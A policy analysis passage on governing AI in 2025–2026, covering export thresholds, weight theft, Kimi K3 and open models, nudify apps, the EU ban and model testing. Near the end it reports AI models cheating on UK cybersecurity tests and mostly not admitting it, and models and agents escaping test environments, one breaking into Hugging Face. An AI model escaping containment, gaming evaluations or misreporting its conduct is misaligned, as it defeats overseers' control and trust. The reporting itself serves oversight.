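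On May 13, 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the whole framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) justifies the decision on the grounds that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The department told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

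The rule was still formally part of the federal regulations in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Another firm, Pillsbury, notes that this left companies to judge how much risk to take. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to rule on the legal status of the press release announcing the withdrawal.

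### Testing the threshold

Running 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at 400 trillion useful operations a second each would take a little over three months to reach 10²⁶ operations. In 2025, using that much computation as a threshold seemed a reasonable way to identify the few companies at the frontier.

It no longer does. In early December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed on X that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many of the models used considerably fewer, and that the totals include the later stages of training.

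In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, may well be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ operations. A rule with this threshold could therefore have covered the one or two models that worried officials most in 2026, but it would have missed many that had been at the frontier a few months before.

The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) warned of this problem in 2024. NTIA's *Recommendations* accept a count of operations as a first step in deciding which models to examine, but predict that better methods will make any such number out of date. The agency's example was Meta's Llama 3, whose version with 8 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several tests. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI says its newest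 model turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times more efficiently than its previous one, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. After one such improvement, a developer could use 4 × 10²⁵ operations to get the ability that used to take 10²⁶.

The exemption for weaker closed models had the same flaw, because BIS also measured their power by operations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a free Chinese model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and outperformed an American closed model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶. The American company would have needed a licence to export the worse model. If the Chinese developer had been less efficient and used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold, which the National Law Review describes as floating upwards, would have risen too, and the American company would have needed no licence.

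A regulator could instead measure what models can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies set themselves common limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This measure automatically accounts for better methods. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ a lot in their ability to carry out a cyberattack.

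### Theft

A licence requirement restrains companies that obey the law, but these companies already had little wish to sell their most valuable file to the Chinese army. Closed weights are more likely to reach a prohibited user through theft than through a sale.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open model whose size is public, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and would take a little over six hours to send at one gigabit a second. A thief who copied a model's weights would avoid the cost of training it. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours at the speed assumed above, or about $140 million if a chip rents for $2 an hour, not counting research.

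Someone with permission to use the weights can also leak them. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and someone posted them on a public forum within about a week.

One defence is to cap how fast a server can send data out. At 10 megabits a second, copying a file of K3's size would take 26 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The server could still send about 200 answers of a thousand words each every second. But a big provider needs many servers, and a thief who could take a different piece of the file from each of 100 capped servers would need only six hours.

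Much of the burden of protecting weights comes from work that becomes slower or impossible. Researchers get more done when many of them can copy and change a model freely, and customers abroad get quicker answers from a data centre nearby, but every extra copy has to be guarded. A developer will accept that burden only up to a point. It has a good reason to prevent theft, because it would lose sales if a competitor got its model, but it would not pay for the damage if criminals used the model to attack a hospital. Left alone, it will probably spend less on security than would be best for the public.

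Security standards set by the government could correct that. The 2025 rule included some for weights stored abroad, and these might have done more good than the licences. They would not have covered the original copies, because most developers' servers are in the United States. Thieves can break into data centres there as readily as into foreign ones.

A competitor may not need a model's weights, because it can transfer part of the model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. The White House accused Moonshot of doing this with Kimi K3.

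### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, launched K3 on July 16, 2026, two weeks after Anthropic brought back Fable 5. Fortune (2026) calls K3 the largest open-weight language model available and gives its size as 2.7 trillion parameters, but Moonshot's own figure is 2.8 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. DeepSeek's V4 has 1.6 trillion.

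K3 took first place on a public leaderboard for front-end code, the part of a website or app that users see. The release added to a fall in technology shares, and the Nasdaq index dropped 1.4% the next day. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 performed near the frontier at a 40% lower price. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) cautioned that people had been using K3 for only hours and that early tests might exaggerate its reliability in ordinary work. Moonshot had also not yet published the weights, which it promised for July 27, so nobody outside the company could examine or modify the model.

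Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers for K3 three days after it began selling the model as a service, because it had run out of computing power, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. American chip controls may have added to the incentive to publish, since a developer without enough chips to serve its customers gives up less revenue by letting others run its model.

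The Trump administration responded within a week. Caixin Global (2026) reports that on July 22 Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if the government confirmed the theft of intellectual property, it could sanction Moonshot or add it to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it.

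The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. When K3 came out, Anthropic had offered Fable for about 18 days, including three in June before the shutdown. Developers normally spend months training a model of K3's size, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only near the end of training. It may have taken more from older Claude models, given the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from May to July.

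On July 24 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter arguing that open models are vital for security, innovation and technological independence. It asked for targeted rules instead of broad restrictions. The signatories grew from 25 organisations to 132 within days and came to include Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies separately opposed sanctions. Nvidia benefits commercially from open models because people who run them need chips. Commercial interest is a harder explanation for OpenAI and Google signing, since K3 competes with their products. However, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called a world dominated by open weights "a dystopian hellscape" in a post.

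Moonshot published K3's weights in the last week of July. Sanctions could still have hurt the company, but they could not have removed the model from anybody's computer. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would not necessarily have stopped its next release, since Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) was already on the list when it released an even more worrying model in September.

### How far behind are open models?

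In the first days after Kimi K3's launch, analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* had the impression that the model had reduced China's lag behind the United States to "a matter of weeks".

A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China gives a firmer estimate for one dangerous skill, cyberattacks, where the latest measured gap between closed and open models is about five months. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The federal standards agency NIST found Zhipu's model to be the most capable open model yet for cyberattacks.

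The five-month figure measures the lag behind a closed model that the public knew about. The lag behind unannounced models is longer, because companies finish models well before they announce them. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 that the company has not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

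NTIA calls the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway". When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, officials can expect an open one to gain it later, and they have until then to act. The 2025 rule had a four-month public comment period. With a comment period that long, an agency that began drafting a rule when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would barely have finished reviewing the comments when Zhipu published its model five months later.

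### No recall, for good or ill

Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar compare open models with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Open models can be harder to find than network equipment. A company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and the buyer of that product may never learn where the model came from.

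Even if officials traced every business that used a model, they would still miss the copies on private computers. NTIA concluded that it may be impossible to fully remove an ability from open models once one of them has it, so restrictions work best before any open model has it.

Safeguards don't solve the problem, because users can train them away. The House committee estimates that removing them from Zhipu's model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing. That is more than the roughly $200 it took with Llama 2, but it would not deter a criminal group that expects to make millions.

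The committee cites South Korea as an example of the possible consequences. Over a few days in late September and early October, attackers broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports, they used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek could not have suspended a model that was running on the attackers' own machines.

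Permanence can also be an advantage. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers keeps its records in the building, and no official can switch the model off the way Fable was switched off for its users on a Friday evening.

Open weights also help researchers. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* cites work in which researchers used the weights of Mistral 7B, a small French model, to cut the computing power needed for fine-tuning to a tenth. They could not have done this through an API that returned only answers. Safety researchers often need the weights too, because they examine or change a model's internal workings. The House committee worries that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't reveal, and outsiders can at least go beyond those tests when a model is open.

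Competition matters most to companies that pay for AI. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) describes how Anysphere (which makes the programming tool Cursor), Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese open models for programming, helping customers and taking inventory. The committees found that price, easy customisation and good performance drew American businesses to these models, and that no American open model matched them on price and performance. A ban on these models would force the companies to pay closed developers more or settle for something worse.

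### What a model adds

Criminals could break into banks before DeepSeek existed, so a fair assessment of an open model can't count every crime committed with it. NTIA used the test of *marginal risk*, which asks how much danger a model adds to what people can already do with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

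Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters would do $100 million of damage a year with existing tools and $110 million if they also had a new open model. The model's marginal risk is $10 million a year, even if they use it in every fraud. Officials should compare that $10 million with the model's marginal benefit, which excludes anything honest users could have done just as well with an older model.

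By this test, the South Korean attacks are weak evidence against open release. The attackers chose a DeepSeek model, but they might have done the same damage with another open model or a resold account.

NTIA applied the test in 2024, when it considered whether the government should restrict, monitor or actively promote open weights, and it chose monitoring. NTIA's *Conclusion* states that the evidence on marginal risks and benefits was not enough to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. In a response to NTIA's consultation, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that no published study had measured how much a model trained on virology papers would help someone develop a biological weapon.

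The agency recommended that officials collect evidence on each risk, decide in advance what result would be alarming, and prepare a response. It admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. The agency wanted officials to track how quickly open models were catching up, and Zhipu's model is the kind of warning it had in mind.

The test can miss harm that builds up as many developers publish models one after another. If each of ten new models raises the expected harm by 5% over the one before, a regulator could approve every model for adding little and still allow a total increase of 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). To avoid this, the regulator could compare each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, as well as with the latest rivals.

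The answer also depends on what other developers will do. The invented model above would do $10 million of damage a year. If a competitor will publish an equally capable one in five months anyway, blocking the first model prevents only about $4 million of harm. The delay could be worth much more if software companies used the five months to fix the flaws the model would have found.

### Licensing and testing before release

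The government could require a licence to publish the weights of the most capable models, or ban publication and allow customers to use such models only through an API. NTIA thought these measures would heavily burden developers and researchers, and that the government should have substantial evidence of risk before adopting them. Opponents would also challenge them by arguing that weights, like source code, are protected speech. A milder version would require staged release, which Z.AI used for GLM-5.3.

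Anthropic's June 2026 proposal to let the government block dangerous models was broader because it would cover both open and closed models. Penalties would depend on the developer's worldwide revenue. Anthropic, like OpenAI and Google, competes with free models, so it would benefit if fewer of them were released.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, used K3 to argue against such powers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his view that "permissionless innovation is how America won the internet" and explains the implied argument that the United States would spend its time building approval systems that China would never use. He has a point about open models in particular, because a Chinese developer doesn't need American permission to publish, and an American who wants an unapproved model can download a Chinese one.

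But the objection is weaker for the most advanced models. The strongest models in 2026 were American, and a company that published the weights of one would have given away an ability that no Chinese developer could yet offer. A licence requirement could keep such a model closed for the five months or so before an open one caught up, but it would be of little use for an American model no better than K3.

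Testing is a less drastic option than licensing if the developer remains free to ignore the result. In August 2026 an article in Tech Policy Press argued that the government's reviews of AI risk should cover open models as well as closed ones. It reported that K3, an open model, had escaped from cybersecurity researchers' test environment but had not broken into anyone else's systems. Closed models from Anthropic and Meta had done worse. These incidents give no reason to exempt open models from review, and the developer of a closed model can at least withdraw it afterwards.

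American testers can do little about a Chinese model before its weights are released. They had 11 days between K3's launch and the promised release of its weights to test it through Moonshot's service, and they could not retrain it to see what it would do without safeguards. If they had found something alarming, they could have asked Moonshot to wait and warned the makers of vulnerable software. NIST's assessment of Zhipu's model could also inform defenders, but the model was already available to everyone.

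### Rules for buyers

A government with no power over a foreign publisher can still tell its own agencies and contractors what to use. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from all federal civilian agencies' computer systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

The November report by the two House chairmen, which makes 12 recommendations, would extend this approach. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the chairmen want to bar models developed in China from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They also propose systematic tests of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

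These channel controls apply to the recipients of models. They could work fairly well on federal contractors, which have known addresses and want to keep their contracts. The main difficulty is renamed models. The bill of materials matters because a contractor can't remove a Chinese model from its software if its supplier has not disclosed that the model is there.

The rules would protect the buyer from models that contain hidden faults or give biased answers, and would make the country less dependent on Chinese developers. They would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals don't need a federal contract to use the models. Banning DeepSeek from the systems of every bank in Seoul would not have stopped the attackers from using it in the South Korean break-ins, which the chairmen cite to show the danger of Chinese models.

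American software companies want Congress to keep these models available. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance made that case in early December, arguing that open models lower the cost of AI across many industries. The chairmen seem to accept part of the argument, since they also recommend an effort to build American open models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) reports that Congress had advanced a bill in September that would promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. That might win over businesses, which mostly want something cheap that works, but it would also add to the number of capable models that nobody can recall.

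### China's position

NTIA recognised in 2024 that the success of restrictions would depend heavily on other countries adopting similar ones. China has so far done the opposite. Its central government, the State Council, has directed that an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence" be built, according to the House committee. The committee also cites researchers at a state academy who described a strategy of exporting cheap technology and then tying foreign users to it. State investment funds and subsidised computing help the leading developers survive heavy losses. Beijing's city government promoted K3's release on its own website.

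The committee is making a case against China, and its examples can easily suggest more planning than there was. Moonshot had its own reason to publish K3. It could not serve all the customers it had attracted. American companies also gave away models for years without the US government ordering them to.

Free access may not last. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and the committee says the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models. It might do so to earn money from companies that have come to depend on them, or to keep an advantage for itself. The Chinese and American governments also share at least one reason to keep the most dangerous future models closed, because an attacker can use Zhipu's model against Chinese banks and power grids as easily as against American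 ones.

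## App stores, model-hosting sites and "nudify" apps

Most people use AI through a phone app or a website and never download model weights, so app stores and hosting sites can still affect who uses a model that is free to copy. One test of this influence has been "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person, usually a woman, into a realistic nude image or sex video without that person's consent.

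### How an app store controls what it sells

A developer who wants to sell an iPhone app has to register with Apple, accept its rules and submit the app for review. Google Play works much the same way. Either company can reject an app, remove it later or close the developer's account. The stores also usually handle in-app payments and keep up to 30%, so a removed app loses new paying customers as well as new downloads. The app generally stays on the phones of people who already have it.

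Reviewing apps before listing them is a private form of pre-market approval. Apple says it decides most submissions within a day. It reports that it reviewed more than 7.7 million in 2024, or over 20,000 a day, and rejected about 1.9 million. That volume leaves little time for each review.

A reviewer can learn nearly everything a calculator app can do by using it for a few minutes. An AI image app is harder to review because it often just sends the user's photo to the developer's server, where the developer can change the model or loosen its filters after the store has approved the app.

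### Dozens of apps that broke the rules

*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published in January 2026 by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reports 64 such apps, with 55 in Google's store, 47 in Apple's and 38 in both. The group searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested apps on AI-generated pictures of fictional women.

People had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had earned $117 million. The download figure measures reach better than abuse, because many of the apps were general face-swap or video apps, and most of their users may never have used them to undress anyone in an image. The project also counted apps that could show a person in a bikini but not nude.

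Apple and Google already prohibited sexual apps, and Google specifically banned "apps that claim to undress people". But several of the apps were presented only as tools for face swaps, talking avatars or virtual clothes fittings, and produced nudity when a tester asked for it. One of them, DreamFace, was rated suitable for nine-year-olds in Apple's store.

Some developers could have done better quite easily. The app AI Dress Up detected nudity in a test image and blurred it, but let the tester tap to reveal it. After the project contacted the Polish developer, the company released an Android version with stronger checks and said the iPhone version needed more work. The iPhone version of another app, WonderSnap, refused a request for a topless video, but the version from Google's store fulfilled it.

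The stores acted quickly once they had the project's list. The project published a second investigation in April, and they removed more apps.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Apps found in January | 47 | 55 |
| Removed after the January report | 28 (27 by the project's count) | 31 |
| Removed after the April report | 15 | 7 |

For the April report, the project searched the stores from new accounts using seven search terms. About 40% of the apps in the results could make women appear nude or scantily clad, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans*. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reports that the stores also ran advertisements for similar apps. eWeek's *Apple, Google Face Scrutiny as ‘Nudify’ Apps Hit 483M Downloads* gives a lower download total than the January report did,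 but the two reports covered different sets of apps, so the difference is not evidence of a decline.

The stores profit from the nudify apps they miss. At a 30% commission, the apps' $117 million in lifetime revenue would have brought the stores at most $35 million. Apple and Google each take in hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so the cost of testing every app thoroughly probably explains more than this commission does about why they miss these apps.

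An app store's commercial interests may matter more when the app belongs to a large partner. In January, users of the social network X were using its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and sometimes children in photos. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove both X and the separate Grok app, but the companies kept them. Removing X would have cut off millions of people who used it for other things. X first limited image generation to paying users and later said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. By then Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation and the European Commission had ordered X to keep relevant documents, so it is hard to tell whether the stores influenced that decision.

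### Sites that host models

The start-up Hugging Face runs the best-known site for publishing AI models. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, the programming site GitHub and the image-model site Civitai dealt with harmful uploads. At the time, these sites mostly made their own rules.

In 2022, the researcher Yannic Kilcher retrained an open language model on more than 130 million posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. He used it to post more than 30,000 messages on the same forum, then uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. Three days later, the company's chief executive criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model up if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors run it without technical skill. Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case, and its staff eventually blocked all access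 to the model.

One user objected that "a model is a tool". GPT-4chan could produce abuse, but it could also help researchers build software that detects abuse. Gorwa and Veale think this makes models harder to moderate than ordinary posts. A moderator can look at a photo and decide whether it breaks the rules, but a model can produce any number of pictures that nobody has seen yet. A model may also reproduce illegal or copyrighted material from its training data, so the host has to consider both what the file contains and how people might use it.

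Hosting sites have responded with licences that forbid certain uses, limits on who can download a model, and automated moderation. Licences offer weak protection because hosts can't see how people use a model after downloading it. Limiting downloads works better, but only until an approved user shares the file. App stores have more control, especially on iPhones, because iPhone owners in most countries can't easily install apps from elsewhere.

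Hosting sites have since tightened their rules. Hugging Face now prohibits sexual content made without consent. Civitai went further in May 2025 and banned all models designed to imitate real people.

Before that ban took effect, Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford had counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models that imitated identifiable people, many of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the models depicted women. Most were small add-on files that teach a general image model one person's appearance. Someone could make one from about 20 photos in 15 minutes on a good home computer. Many of the models' descriptions made clear that they were intended for making sexual images, though not every download led to one.

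Payment companies strongly influenced Civitai's change of policy. Civitai restricted some extreme sexual content in April 2025 to satisfy them, but its card processor dropped it the following month. Within days, Civitai announced the ban on imitating real people, citing new laws as well as pressure from payment companies. A payment company can act against a site whose owner ignores complaints, without examining any models. But it may also cut off lawful adult material, and Civitai's ban covered even models of people who had agreed to be imitated.

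Users saved many of the banned models and moved them elsewhere. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that Hugging Face was hosting more than 5,000 of them. That is about a seventh of the Oxford total, so the ban probably made these models harder to find, though nobody can count the private copies.

### Websites, bots and home computers

Nudify services also operate on ordinary websites, outside the app stores. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten most-visited sites received more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU. The investigation tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight started to undress the person without requiring payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

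Other services run as bots inside messaging apps. In 2024 Wired found at least 50 bots on Telegram that claimed to make explicit images. Together they listed more than four million monthly users, though that total may count people who use several bots more than once. A bot doesn't need its own app store listing because it runs inside a messaging app that already has one.

People with a suitable computer can avoid all of these services by running an open image model such as Stable Diffusion at home. This takes more skill than uploading a photo, and a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may not bother. The websites make it easier by running open models for visitors. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the sites sent photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of an open model from Alibaba.

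Nobody has measured how many people switch to a website or bot when a store removes an app, and the websites were already popular before the removals. But the websites also depend on gatekeepers. They use services from Google and from Cloudflare, which helps keep websites online, and the investigators found ads on Meta for the platform behind one site.

Search engines also bring visitors. In October 2026 Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They placed 50, including 46 women, in the broad category of people "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online. Another group of 22 appeared on pages that linked their names and biographies to a nudify tool visitors could use to make such images. For 26 members, search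 results still listed pages on sites that had since lost their domain.

Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result for a site once the authorities seize its domain. They also want app stores, payment providers, hosting companies and domain registrars to be legally required to check whom they serve. They say most of the harm happens on small, often offshore sites. Such sites can ignore a regulator more easily than they can operate without a payment company.

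### The EU ban

An EU ban on "nudify" systems began to apply on December 2, 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It prohibits companies from offering a system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

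A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to make such material, or if people could foreseeably and repeatedly make it with the system and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. An ordinary image editor can therefore stay on the market if it has good filters and its maker fixes reported failures. A business that uses AI breaks the rule only if it sets out to make the forbidden images. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that "this is not a strict prohibition" (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, 2026).

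The ban is narrower than the Tech Transparency Project's count. It excludes cartoons and any picture in which intimate parts stay covered, so an app that only edits photos to show women in bikinis would normally be legal, though it may break a store's own rules.

A service that sells nude images of real people has to collect reliable evidence that the person depicted agreed. Mantzarlis found that the big websites mainly asked users to tick a box confirming this. The user is usually not the person in the photo, so a ticked box does not seem to be reliable evidence.

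The ban is mainly a form of product inspection, carried out after launch. It sets a standard for the product, but no official tests an image generator against it beforehand. Authorities mostly have to find an offending system once it is in use and order it off the market. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Inspectors will have trouble testing nudify sites. Journalists use invented faces to avoid making nude images of real people, but the law protects only real people, so a site could claim that it would have refused a real woman's photo. Mantzarlis suggests a legally protected test with photos donated by volunteers, or giving regulators full access to how the sites process images. Donated photos would work if the tester gave the site no proof of consent, because producing a nude image anyway would show that the site didn't check for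 consent.

The Commission is also putting pressure on the distribution channel. It formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent these tools from spreading, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Sky TG24's *Deepfake sessuali e AI* (2026) adds that the Commission asked how the companies assess the risk of contributing to violence against women and how they keep users, including children, from downloading illegal apps. The ban applies to those who supply or use AI systems and does not mention app stores.

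Who enforces the ban depends on how a system is built and where it runs. The Commission supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform, which would include Grok on X. It also supervises systems whose maker developed the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority normally supervises a small website that runs somebody else's open model.

Many member states were not ready to enforce the rules. In June, only eight of the 27 had named a national authority, according to Soares, and most of those eight still needed a national law before they could act. Austria had not named one by December 2, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from Die Grünen, the country's Green party. Germany was further along, and its network regulator received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, according to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*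 (2026). The Commission is taking comments until January 8, 2027, on draft guidelines explaining the rules, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The tenth, which operated under Estonian law, appeared to have closed. One day is too short to judge the ban, but these sites were the most visible targets, and the authorities had known the start date since July.

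Open models were a particular worry while the law was under discussion. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German group that studies automated systems, warned in April that developers who took sensible precautions might become liable for what strangers did with their models. Under the final text, what a developer must do about reported misuse depends partly on how it released the model. Anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the altered version, according to Köver. That is fair to the original developer, but regulators may never learn who altered the model. The AI Act has also generally exempted purely personal use, so criminal law may matter more than this ban for someone who makes such an image at home.

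### DeepSeek's app

In early 2025 regulators also used app stores to act against DeepSeek's chatbot app, which sent users' personal data to China. Several data protection authorities suspected that this was illegal.

Italy's authority asked DeepSeek for information on January 28, 2025. The app disappeared from both stores in Italy the next day, and on January 30 the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February at the regulator's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. Downloads resumed in late April after the company changed its privacy policy.

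In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, after DeepSeek had ignored a request to comply with European law or withdraw the app. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove it.

Throughout this period, anyone in these countries could download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model from Hugging Face. This did little to undermine the regulators, because someone who runs R1 on their own computer sends no data to DeepSeek. The harm came from the company's service, and the app stores controlled one of the main ways to reach it. Nudify tools are different because the harm comes from the images, which are just as damaging when someone makes them on their own computer.

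### Fast, cheap and hard to appeal

An app store can remove a product worldwide in hours, at almost no cost to taxpayers, while the EU's ban began to apply almost five months after it was adopted. By Kraakman's test for gatekeepers, Apple and Google are clearly able to stop much of this trade. They are less reliable at looking for it, since most of the removals in 2026 followed investigations by others.

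Stricter automatic review would catch more bad apps but also reject more harmless ones. In a hypothetical pool of 100,000 image apps, of which 1% can undress people, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of the rest would stop 900 harmful apps and reject 1,980 harmless ones. Some of the harmless ones might be medical or clothes-fitting apps, which the EU law is specifically meant to protect. Human reviewers could correct many of the mistakes, but the store would have to pay for them.

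A wrongly rejected developer can appeal to the store, but the same company hears the appeal. In the EU, the Digital Services Act entitles developers to an explanation and lets them complain, including to an outside dispute body. Elsewhere, their rights depend largely on their contract with the store. A store can also act on a government's request without the evidence a court would require. In October 2025, Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration officers, after the US Justice Department demanded it without a court order. The developer disputed that the app broke any law.

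## Testing and inspecting AI models already in use

Apple and Google removed many of the nudify apps only after outsiders had tested them. Other testers now examine the AI models themselves. Some work for governments, some inside AI companies with permission, and some use the same API as any customer. They differ in how much they can see and in whether anyone has to act on what they find.

### What the EU can demand

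Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If the documents are not enough, or if the office is investigating a serious risk, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can then require the maker to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

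Makers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is very little time to finish a contested case. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but many of them fund research or promote the use of AI instead of checking models.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", whose makers must test them for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The law presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule of 2025. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk based on its abilities, which partly solves the problem that developers can build more capable models with less computing.

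An order to withdraw a model would work if the model were closed, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed, but it could not remove copies of an open model that people had already downloaded.

The AI Act treats software for uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk. Before selling such software, the maker must make sure it meets the law's requirements. This resembles pre-market approval, except that the maker usually does the checking. These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys, according to the National Law Review.

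Britain's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. The White House finished a framework for evaluating models in August but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train models to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

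### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to get a model shortly before its release, when training was nearly over. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Apollo, which itself evaluates models for AI companies, says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage such tests normally cover. The danger can also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model, which a test of the finished model can't show.

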